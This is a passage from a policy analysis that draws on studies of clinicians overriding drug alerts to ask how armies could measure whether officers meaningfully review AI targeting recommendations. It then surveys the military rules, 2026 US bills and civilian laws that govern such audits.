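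### Override rates and the quality of overrides

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of drug alerts. Clinicians overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of the alerts, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' records to decide whether the overrides were medically justified. They judged 29.4 to 100 percent of the overrides justified.

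The override rate was a poor guide to the share of overrides that were appropriate. Two of the studies covered alerts about drug interactions in intensive care in 2016. Rehr and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 87 percent of these alerts and that none of the overrides was appropriate. Wong and colleagues found an override rate of 92 percent and judged 82 percent of the overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues list no criteria for Rehr's figure of zero, which may partly reflect strict judges.

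Two studies make a fairer comparison because they cover the same 36 primary-care practices in the Boston area over the same three years, 2009 to 2011, and two of the same doctors helped to judge the cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts. Prescribers overrode 60.2 percent of them, even though the practices had already tuned the software to remove many pointless alerts. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 68.2 percent of the 496 appropriate. Most of the rest exposed patients to serious risks, including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

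*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of the alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of 289 overrides and judged 29.4 percent of them appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved patients whose kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the alert's threshold.

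The override rates in the two studies differ by 18 points, but unjustified overrides made up about 32 percent of overrides in one study and 71 percent in the other. The targeting equivalent would be two approved lists, one with nearly a third of its targets wrong and the other with more than two-thirds wrong.

The figures also set an upper limit on the detection rate. Neither team reviewed the alerts that prescribers heeded, so nobody knows how many of those deserved it. If all of them did, and the sampled overrides were typical, prescribers acted on at most 28 percent of the kidney alerts that mattered and at most about two-thirds of the interaction alerts that mattered. Substantive approval requires a rate above one half, so the kidney decisions would fail even under the most generous assumption about heeded alerts, while the interaction decisions might pass or fail. Determining which would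 require a sample of the heeded alerts too, just as a re-review of targeting needs a sample of rejections.

Doctors can override an even higher share of alerts and still make better decisions. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted more than 4.4 million alerts issued at two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, between 2015 and 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them, and two pharmacists judged 79.5 percent of 307 sampled overrides appropriate.

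| | Alerts | Overridden | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues, drug interactions | 24,849 | 60.2% | 496 | 68.2% |
| Cho and colleagues, kidney risks | 4,120 | 78.2% | 289 | 29.4% |
| Alsaidan and colleagues, all drug alerts | 4.4 million | 95.2% | 307 | 79.5% |

Riyadh's last-place ranking by override rate could be misleading. Four-fifths of its alerts warned that the patient was already getting the same drug, and the software could trigger these warnings unnecessarily. A doctor who ordered nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and each extra tablet could trigger another duplication warning.

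The good average in Riyadh also hides the most dangerous mistakes. Drug-allergy alerts made up less than 1 percent of the total, and doctors overrode 11,122 of them. The pharmacists judged 14 of 37 sampled allergy overrides inappropriate. If that share held for all the allergy overrides, doctors prescribed drugs against a sound allergy warning about 4,200 times, or in a tenth of 1 percent of all overrides. An army whose software mostly finds rocket launchers could similarly report an excellent record overall while its officers approved many wrong nominations of individual people.

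Comparing prescribers with one another is slightly more informative. Among those who received the most kidney alerts, Cho and colleagues compared the 25 most frequent overriders, who dismissed 95 percent of alerts, with the rest, who dismissed 78.9 percent. Similar shares of their overrides were appropriate, 28.4 percent in the first group and 31.6 percent in the second. The frequent overriders therefore wrongly dismissed about 68 of every 100 alerts, and the others about 54. Comparing override rates correctly identified the worse group, but the other group also performed poorly.

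In all of these studies, people had to decide what counts as a justified override, and they agreed with each other far more than radiologists did when scoring discrepancies on the RADPEER scale. Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 between judges, while the radiologists' kappa was 0.11. The most likely explanation is that the alert researchers wrote detailed criteria first. Cho's team revised its criteria until the judges agreed on over 90 percent of 50 trial cases. An army could do the same to make its re-reviews consistent, but if one command used strict criteria and another used loose ones, their results could not be compared. The Riyadh and Boston percentages have this weakness because each team wrote its own criteria.

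### The reasons doctors give

Many hospitals require a reason for each override, usually chosen from a menu. In the Boston practices, prescribers most often chose "will monitor as recommended", a commitment to a later blood test or other check on the patient. They gave this reason for 43.9 percent of the 496 overrides that Slight and colleagues examined.

The researchers then checked whether prescribers had done what they promised. They counted a promise to monitor as kept if the doctor ordered the right test within a set time, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin or 12 weeks for lithium. Doctors had ordered the test in 43 (35.5 percent) of the 121 otherwise appropriate overrides where they had promised to monitor. They had adjusted the dose in 21 of the 35 cases where they said they would. Prescribers' claims that a patient already tolerated the combination were more reliable, since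 in about 81 percent of those cases the patient had been on both drugs long enough to show this.

The researchers found evidence of the desired action for 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. Only 43 percent of the full sample of 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed through, well below the headline figure of 68.2 percent. By the study's figures, staff physicians followed through on about 47 percent of their appropriate overrides, compared with about 75 percent for other prescribers, so more experience did not bring more reliable follow-through.

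Doctors' reasons for overriding alerts can look reassuring when nobody checks them, as at a hospital in Medina, also in Saudi Arabia. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2 percent. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (33.0 percent). Others were that the doctor would adjust the dose (27.1 percent) or that the patient had already tolerated the combination (25.7 percent). Doctors gave no reason for 13.0 percent. The researchers largely accepted these reasons and concluded that doctors were ready to deal with the consequences of about 58 percent of the alerts. They did not check patients' records to see whether anyone had monitored them. If Medina's doctors monitored patients as often as Boston's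 did after promising to, they did so in about 770 of 2,168 cases.

The reasons doctors gave in Riyadh were much less informative. They selected "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7 percent of overrides and "physician approved override", which records only that the doctor overrode the alert, for 43.3 percent. These two entries made up 81 percent of more than four million overrides. Doctors also typed in the box for explanations 13,461 times, but 68 percent of these entries were nonsense, such as a single letter, "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

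Doctors in Riyadh may have been more careless than those in Medina, but the menus of override reasons also differed. Medina's list, like Boston's, consisted mostly of medical reasons, so a doctor in a hurry had to pick something that sounded medical. Riyadh's included several options with no medical content. The choice of options therefore has a large influence on how thoughtful the reasons look, as it would in targeting software that offered "consistent with enemy activity" as a reason.

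One lesson for an army is to check whether officers do what they promise in their reasons for approval. If an officer approves a nomination with the note "will confirm with fresh imagery before strike", a clerk can check the audit log to see whether anybody opened a new image before the attack. This takes a minute per file and requires no judgement about whether the target was genuine. If officers rarely kept these promises, that would be strong evidence that they were writing the phrase by rote. The check would miss anything done outside the system, such as a phone call to the drone crew.

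The people who run an alert system may see no reason to examine overrides. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, information-systems administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents. The doctors who received the alerts judged them by whether they changed how patients were treated. By the administrators' standard, a log with a reason for every override is a success, regardless of what those reasons are.

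### Volume and repetition

Researchers have proposed two explanations for alert fatigue. People may have too much information and too little time to sort the important warnings from the rest, or they may get used to a warning they have seen many times. The first explanation calls for fewer useless alerts, and the second calls for new or redesigned ones.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied alert fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The data covered more than 300,000 drug alerts and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted about 19 percent of the reminders. The likelihood of acceptance fell by 30 percent for each additional reminder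 per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20 percent would accept 14 percent with one more reminder per visit and about 10 percent with two more. It also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

Neither the number of patients a clinician saw in a year nor the number of visits made a difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so the study did not support the idea that people simply get used to them.

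These results come from comparing clinicians, so dismissing alerts might partly cause the repetition. A flu vaccine reminder is likely to return if the doctor dismissed it last time, so a doctor who ignores reminders will probably see more repeats. The workload finding is also weaker than it sounds, because annual totals don't show how rushed a particular afternoon was. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed time pressure and information overload. They also reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as a question about resuscitation wishes when they had opened the chart for something else. The New York data therefore don't show that a targeting reviewer can safely handle 500 files a day. They suggest that an army should also count how many warnings and flags each file contains and how often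 reviewers see the same ones.

The wider evidence on alert volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. People probably pay less attention as warnings accumulate, but nobody can yet say at how many alerts per day this begins, so an army could not take a reliable threshold from medicine.

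Repetition matters for targeting when analysts resubmit refused nominations. If reviewers pay less attention to repeated files, as clinicians seem to with repeated reminders, Reviewer A would let through more than the 66 in 100 wrong nominations calculated earlier. That calculation assumed equal care on every attempt.

Drug alerts in the New York clinics showed almost no pattern, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them and more alerts or more repetition could hardly lower that rate. This is a problem for the newest proposal for measuring alert fatigue, which is to diagnose it from a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) presents this proposal as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The paper also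 examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which was simply the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Measuring the change against a baseline would help an army notice reviewers who started well and then wore out. It would not reveal reviewers who approved everything from the first day, since they caught no errors to begin with and their detection rate could not fall. The army would also need an absolute standard, such as a minimum detection rate on planted errors. To set the baseline, someone would have to judge a sample of decisions while the system is new, when a headquarters is likely to be busiest.

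Ray and colleagues also suggest a way to tell fatigue from underestimating a particular danger. If clinicians override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, they have probably stopped reading them. If the rates differ by type, clinicians may be reading the alerts but underestimating one kind of danger, in which case showing them fewer alerts would not help. An army could compare approval rates for vehicles, buildings and people in the same way, if it also knew how often the software was wrong about each.

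### Seconds per alert

Hospital computers record how long a warning stays on the screen, which researchers call dwell time. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced it as a way to evaluate alerts. Across 25,965 drug interaction alerts, the median was eight seconds, and times ranged from one second to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes). In the longest case the doctor had presumably walked away, and a median is less distorted by such cases than an average.

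Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, measured 1.2 million pop-up alerts over 17 months at Duke University's hospitals and clinics in North Carolina. They left out drug-interaction alerts, which the system could not time. Clinicians closed 67 percent of alerts about inpatients and 39 percent of those about outpatients in under three seconds. Alerts about patient safety stayed open longer, for a median of about five seconds.

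The typical clinician at Duke saw only 12 of these pop-ups a month and spent less than a minute a month on them. Elias and colleagues concluded that fatigue more likely came from the interruption and the triviality of many alerts than from the time they took. So an army could not assume that reviewers were reading the files just because their queues were short.

In an experiment on the same question, 127 university students completed 60 simulated prescribing tasks with few, a moderate number or many alerts. Those who saw few alerts spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups. Whether most of the alerts were relevant made no difference to the time. The participants were not doctors, but the experiment varied the number of alerts deliberately, unlike the hospital data, so other differences between busier and less busy clinicians cannot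 explain the result.

Elias and colleagues studied how outpatient doctors at Duke got used to a new alert, which told them that a patient's blood pressure was too high and asked them to choose or type a response. The median time spent on the alert fell from ten seconds in the first two months to six seconds from the third month on. The drop could reflect fatigue or skill, since doctors who have seen the same alert many times no longer have to read it. The researchers could not establish whether the time spent on an alert affected what the doctor did next.

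Familiarity is a weaker justification for fast reviews in targeting than in medicine. A pop-up asking whether somebody has weighed the patient is the same every time, but each nomination concerns a different person or building. Learning where to look on the screen may save a reviewer a minute, but the reviewer still has to take in facts that no earlier file contained. If review times fall by 40 percent in three months, as they did for the blood-pressure alert, a headquarters should check whether reviewers are opening fewer sources or only finding them faster.

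At Duke, alerts that required a typed reason or a menu choice took a median of 7.1 seconds for inpatients, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 seconds for alerts that could be closed with a single click. People may have spent the extra five seconds or so thinking about the patient, but finding a menu option or typing a meaningless string such as "Gjgfh" also takes about that long. Safety alerts were also more likely to require a response, so some of the difference may come from their content.

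The records a doctor opens after reading an alert are probably better evidence of substantive review than the time the alert stayed on the screen. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* covers 616 alerts that primary-care doctors could open when they chose. Doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 33.8 percent of cases, including 28 percent of the alerts that only gave information and about half of those that recommended a drug or a test. When they did not, the alert stayed open for a median of 15 seconds. A doctor who knows the patient may not need the record, or may consult it later. Still, this rate is a close medical counterpart to the share of targeting approvals that reviewers make after opening the raw evidence.

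### The trial of a near-unavoidable alert

If people dismiss warnings too easily, an obvious remedy is to make dismissal harder. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tried this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. Their alert covered warfarin prescribed with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that doctors agree is dangerous and that makes bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the alert was "nearly" a hard stop: it blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

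The researchers assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to either this alert or the existing system of pharmacist intervention. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2 percent of alerts in the alert group (111 of 194) and 13.5 percent in the pharmacist group (20 of 148).

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the new alert had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed them. Penn Medicine's announcement says that none of the four came to harm, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The board had at first refused to approve the study because it thought the new alert was so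 obviously better that denying it to half the patients would be unethical.

In targeting terms, the alert increased rejections, some of them false. The trial's main measure could not separate correct rejections from false ones because it counted every abandoned order as a success, presumably including the four that delayed treatment. Some patients do need both drugs, and about 300 a year at the two hospitals still received them after the trial, including people with HIV. So the alert may have made doctors better at telling dangerous orders from necessary ones, or only more willing to abandon both.

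An army that made approval deliberately inconvenient, for example by requiring a second officer's code, should also expect more refusals, some of which would let a genuine rocket crew escape. A test with planted errors and confirmed genuine nominations would show whether the inconvenience had improved the checking or only slowed the war. Some people might welcome a slower war for other reasons, but it would not make approvals more substantive.

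The alert in the Philadelphia trial made it harder to disagree with the machine, and agreement rose fourfold, although part of the difference may come from the comparison with pharmacists. Requiring a written reason only when reviewers reject a targeting recommendation probably has a much smaller effect, but it also pushes them towards approval.

### Limits of the comparison

Doctors who dismiss an alert usually know things that the software doesn't. They may have met the patient, seen her take both drugs for a year, or spoken to her specialist. Many justified overrides rest on this kind of independent knowledge. A targeting reviewer has never met the person in the file and often sees only what the system has collected. A reviewer who approves nominations as quickly as doctors dismiss alerts is therefore likely to make more mistakes, but there are no published data to test this.

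Better software also has different effects in the two settings. Most drug alerts have little value, so doctors learn to ignore them. Removing the useless ones should make the rest worth reading, though the tuned system in Boston shows that this has limits. In targeting, better software would make wrong nominations rarer, and reviewers might then catch a smaller share of them because of the low-prevalence effect.

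Hospital researchers can also learn how a decision turned out, because patients come back, their blood tests stay in the record, and a pharmacist can reopen the case years later. Five of the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed tracked harm from drugs, and all five found an increase linked to inappropriate overrides. Reviewers re-examining strikes would be unable to settle many more of their cases.

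Medical mistakes are also often reversible. "Will monitor" is an acceptable reason for overriding an alert because the doctor can stop the drug if the blood test looks bad, though in Boston doctors often didn't order the test. An officer who approves a strike on a person can promise to watch the house until the missile is launched, but after that, monitoring can only show the damage.

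## Who requires these measurements, and who can see them?

Researchers could count unjustified overrides in Boston because the clinics recorded every alert and let outsiders study the records. No treaty expressly requires an army to keep comparable records of how its officers review targets. The main published American, British and NATO rules do not require armies to measure how many wrong nominations their reviewers catch, although some come close to requiring an audit log.

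### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol. But Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

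Most legal writing on these systems focuses on the reviewer's time, knowledge and biases. Wolf argues that the duty applies to every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian. He illustrates this with reported accounts of Lavender, without assuming they are accurate. These stages include deciding which group of people may lawfully be attacked, choosing how to sort individuals into that group and by which features, then finding the chosen person and confirming that the person at the address is the one on the list.

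Wolf gives the example of a factory that lawyers have carefully and correctly judged to be a military target. Pilots then bomb from so high up that they hit a similar-looking civilian factory. If the duty covered only the legal judgement, the pilots' careless identification would not breach it. The same reasoning applies to a militant who has given his phone to his brother, since the software may have rated the militant correctly and still led the army to the wrong man. By this reasoning, the duty falls on the officers who set the software's threshold as well as on the reviewer.

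The word "feasible" limits the duty. On Wolf's reading, an army may weigh the civilian lives a precaution would save against its military disadvantages, such as fewer targets reviewed per day or more genuine targets missed. Reviewer A's checking stopped 70 wrong nominations, but it also lost 45 genuine targets and took about ten more eight-hour shifts than Reviewer B's. People can disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable, but an army must measure its reviewers to have such figures to consider.

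Article 57 does not mention records, so a duty to measure would have to be inferred. A commander who claims that a longer review was not feasible is claiming that it would have achieved little, and needs some evidence for that. This inference seems weak for a single urgent strike, because commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time and nobody expects an officer in a battle to run a trial. It is much stronger for an army that has used the same software on thousands of targets over many months.

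A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal in The Hague wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. Requiring commanders to test whether the evaluation works would modestly extend that duty. This extension could be argued before a future court, but it is not settled law.

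### What military rules cover

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no single level of judgment suits every situation. That is reasonable, because intercepting an incoming missile and bombing a house require different amounts of thought. But without a stated level for each kind of use, there is no standard that anyone could fail to meet.

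The directive requires realistic testing of the weapon, screens that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the department's staff can audit. These requirements apply to weapon systems, so they mostly do not cover software that recommends a target to an officer, who then passes an order to a separate weapon. Even when the software is part of the weapon, a system that engages only targets a person has selected counts as semi-autonomous, which normally exempts it from the directive's review by senior officials. The directive treats the person's approval as the safeguard, so it requires less review of weapons that have it, but it does not require a test of whether the approval step stops any strikes.

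That wording may change. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, by early September.

Britain's rule is broader. Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across the armed forces, including software that only advises, so it would clearly apply to a British version of Maven. It requires project teams to assess ethical risks, test systems throughout their working lives and document the results, and it makes named senior officers responsible for this. But these duties mostly concern the system and the project that builds it, and the published text sets no minimum detection rate for reviewers.

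NATO's principles for AI, adopted in 2021, also cover AI applications in general. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and applications that people can understand and trace, with checks by NATO or the member states. The alliance bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so the principles now apply to real targeting software. The principles let each member decide what a check consists of, so one ally could keep full audit logs while another kept only a list of approved targets.

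### The American bills of 2026

The war with Iran prompted several proposals in Congress to put such rules into law. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in June. Most of its requirements, unlike the directive's, would apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, which would include recommendation software. To the maximum extent practicable, each system would have to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", detailed enough for a review after an attack.

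That clause comes close to requiring an audit log that could show whether an officer opened the intercepts. But its purpose is review after an engagement, and a rejected nomination doesn't lead to one. The Pentagon could therefore comply by keeping full records only for approved targets, and nobody could then estimate a reviewer's detection rate.

Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation, to intervene and to ensure that the law is followed. Meeting that definition would show that someone could have refused a recommendation, but not whether they would have. The closest the bill comes to measuring performance is requiring the Pentagon's chief weapons tester to publish benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". But those benchmarks apply to AI in autonomous weapons, which the bill defines as weapons that select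 and engage targets without further human intervention. A system in which a person approves each target would not need to meet them.

The bill would also create a central repository of incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's reporting systems. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. If officers took this literally, Reviewer A would file 70 reports for every 1,000 nominations and Reviewer B would file none. The hundred errors B missed would enter the repository only if somebody discovered them later. A committee that saw only the totals might conclude that A's unit had the worse software, so the repository would also need to include the number of nominations and a separate estimate of the error rate.

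According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill contains language that largely follows a proposal by the senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial portions of Kelly's. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", adds an incident repository, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The article's summary of the draft lists records of target selection data and logic but not of operator actions, which would show whether anybody checked the recommendations. The summary may simply have left them out. The testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

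Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is stricter in some respects. It covers weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", requires a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and requires records of both the commander's and the operators' actions. It would also require the system to promptly show operators the quality and sufficiency of the data it relies on. At Minab, this could have alerted the people approving the strike to the age of the intelligence.

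The HALO Act covers recommendations only if they come from an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon could argue that this excludes Maven because it is an information system that several weapons draw on. Like the directive, the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons that cannot act autonomously from the review before development and fielding. Its audit provisions are for Pentagon staff with the necessary clearance. The Debrief reports that other sections require regular reports to Congress and protect whistleblowers.

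In July, the House of Representatives passed its own defence bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, says the programme is meant to identify, track, analyse and fix problems across the Defense Department's AI systems. Those systems could include targeting software. But a reviewer's habit of approving everything does not look like an incident or a vulnerability until a strike goes visibly wrong.

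| | Covers stand-alone recommendation software | Records of what reviewers did | Who would see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Mostly not | Not expressly | Pentagon staff |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Mainly risk assessments and tests | Ministry of Defence |
| NATO principles | Yes | Left to members | NATO or members |
| Kelly's bill | Yes | Yes, for review after an attack | Pentagon, with classified briefings on incidents for Congress |
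| HALO Act | Disputable | Yes, including the commander's actions | Cleared Pentagon staff |
| House reporting programme | Probably | Incidents only | Defense Department |

None of the rules or proposals in the table would require anyone to measure rejection rates or decision times, or to run blind re-reviews or tests with planted errors. In a statement that Representative Sara Jacobs's office (2026) released with another House proposal, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, Sofia Guerra of the advocacy group Win Without War came closer to the problem by naming "rubber-stamp approvals" as one way such systems fail.

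By early December none of the bills had become law. The committee approved the Senate's defence bill by 18 votes to 9 in June. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the lack of transparency over the war. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill, largely because of the war. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text. Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote*, from early December, appeared beside a headline describing support for the bill as "tenuous".

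If Congress does not finish work on the proposals before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help the proposals, though the president could still veto them.

### How civilian law tests human involvement

Outside the military, regulators and courts already have to decide whether a person's involvement in an automated decision is real. European data-protection law gives people rights against significant decisions made solely by automated means, so companies have a reason to add a nominal human reviewer, which may let them escape those rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses this by counting a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

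Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and argued in a Dutch court that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement amounted to much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had to prove that the review had substance because it held the records.

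In the same group of rulings, the court held that trade secrets did not justify refusing to explain such decisions to drivers. Later that year, another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay more than half a million euros for failing to comply fully. These cases show that a court can make an organisation account for its reviewers, but that the organisation may still withhold information.

A regulator can inspect a system before anyone complains. The ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, while others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. The audits mostly examined the software and how suppliers handled data, and did not measure how many bad rejections recruiters caught. But they found problems that job applicants could not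 have found themselves, just as a family in Gaza could not look up a targeting threshold. The suppliers agreed to the audits, which suggests that outside inspection need not be hostile.

The EDPS has the clearest standard of any of these bodies. Its 2025 paper defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves decisions. It supervises the EU's own institutions, but the law that gives it this authority excludes the EU's military missions.

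Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias and letting them override the output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the system's logs must identify those people. Lawmakers may waive the two-person rule in policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

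The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It may therefore require two named reviewers for a match that leads a security guard to stop someone at a stadium, but not for a match that an army uses to choose a bombing target. The exclusion exists because national security remains the responsibility of the member states, which could still adopt the two-person rule in their own military regulations.

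### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. An audit log reveals which phones an army intercepts and what its satellites can see. If enemy fighters knew Lavender's threshold or the features behind its ratings, they could change their behaviour to stay below the threshold. Even a detection rate might help an enemy if it covered one kind of target. For example, if an army published that its reviewers miss 80 percent of fake rocket launchers, its enemy would have a reason to build more fakes.

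Openness can also reduce candour. An officer who expects a court to read the log may stop recording doubts. Kelly modelled his repository on aviation safety systems, which partly avoid this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes, but that protection makes the reports less useful for holding anyone responsible.

The argument for speed is that a slow army loses targets and soldiers. General Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. He added that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of force.

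Speed is a fair objection to some extra checks before a strike, such as a second officer for every urgent target, but a very weak objection to measurement. Software can record clicks without slowing anyone down, officers can re-review a sample the following month, and a few planted errors add little work.

The need for secrecy is a better reason to protect individual files than to withhold totals. If an army reported, six months late, that its reviewers had handled 40,000 nominations, rejected 1,900 over doubts about identity and caught 60 percent of planted errors, an enemy would learn almost nothing it could use. The American surveillance court publishes figures on its secret cases every year. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects how the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence use surveillance powers, and publishes error counts that do not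 identify their sources.

Secrecy also protects armies from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves in a given case. The dispute over Lavender has lasted more than two years partly because the officers cannot show their logs and the army refuses to release them.

### Who could hold the data

Commanders need the figures most often because they decide how many reviewers to assign and how many nominations to send to them. They also have the most to lose from a bad result. After the Minab strike, the inquiry's findings stayed for months with the command that had carried out the strike. Commanders should therefore see their own units' results, but other people should see them too.

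An inspector general has security clearance, investigators and some distance from operations, so the office is well suited to drawing samples and checking logs. But inspectors can be denied access, as when Pentagon officials refused to let the department's inspectors use its progress-tracking tool. Britain's commissioner has a statutory right to information and to the agencies' systems. A military inspector without such a right would depend on the people under inspection to cooperate.

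Legislators on defence and intelligence committees can hear classified evidence, and they control the budget. Kelly's bill would give them a classified briefing at least every six months on trends and risks in the incident repository, but the Pentagon would choose what to present. Committees would learn more if the law fixed the figures and definitions in advance, so that an army could not report only outright refusals one year and every altered strike the next. Politics also affects their interest, since a majority may not want to examine its own president's war and an opposition may look only for scandal.

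Allies have a practical reason to ask for these measurements, because they share intelligence and sometimes carry out strikes that another country's staff prepared. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and secondary explosions killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch officer had the power to veto the country's strikes, but a Dutch commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and had too little information of its own.

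An officer in that position can refuse a strike but cannot judge the evidence behind it, like the reviewer who sees only a score. Allies could make access to review statistics a condition of sharing a targeting system, though a small country has little leverage over the country that supplies the software.

Courts have the strongest powers to demand records, but they seldom use them on targeting. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, claiming that it was linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner denied this and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected the suit without examining how anyone had verified the target, because it considered the decision to attack a political question that judges should not review.

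European courts have been more willing to review military operations, and a war crimes prosecutor might want to know how an officer reached a decision. Either would need the log to be kept for years. The record-keeping clauses in Kelly's bill and the HALO Act set no minimum period for keeping logs, so a log could be deleted before a case reached a judge.
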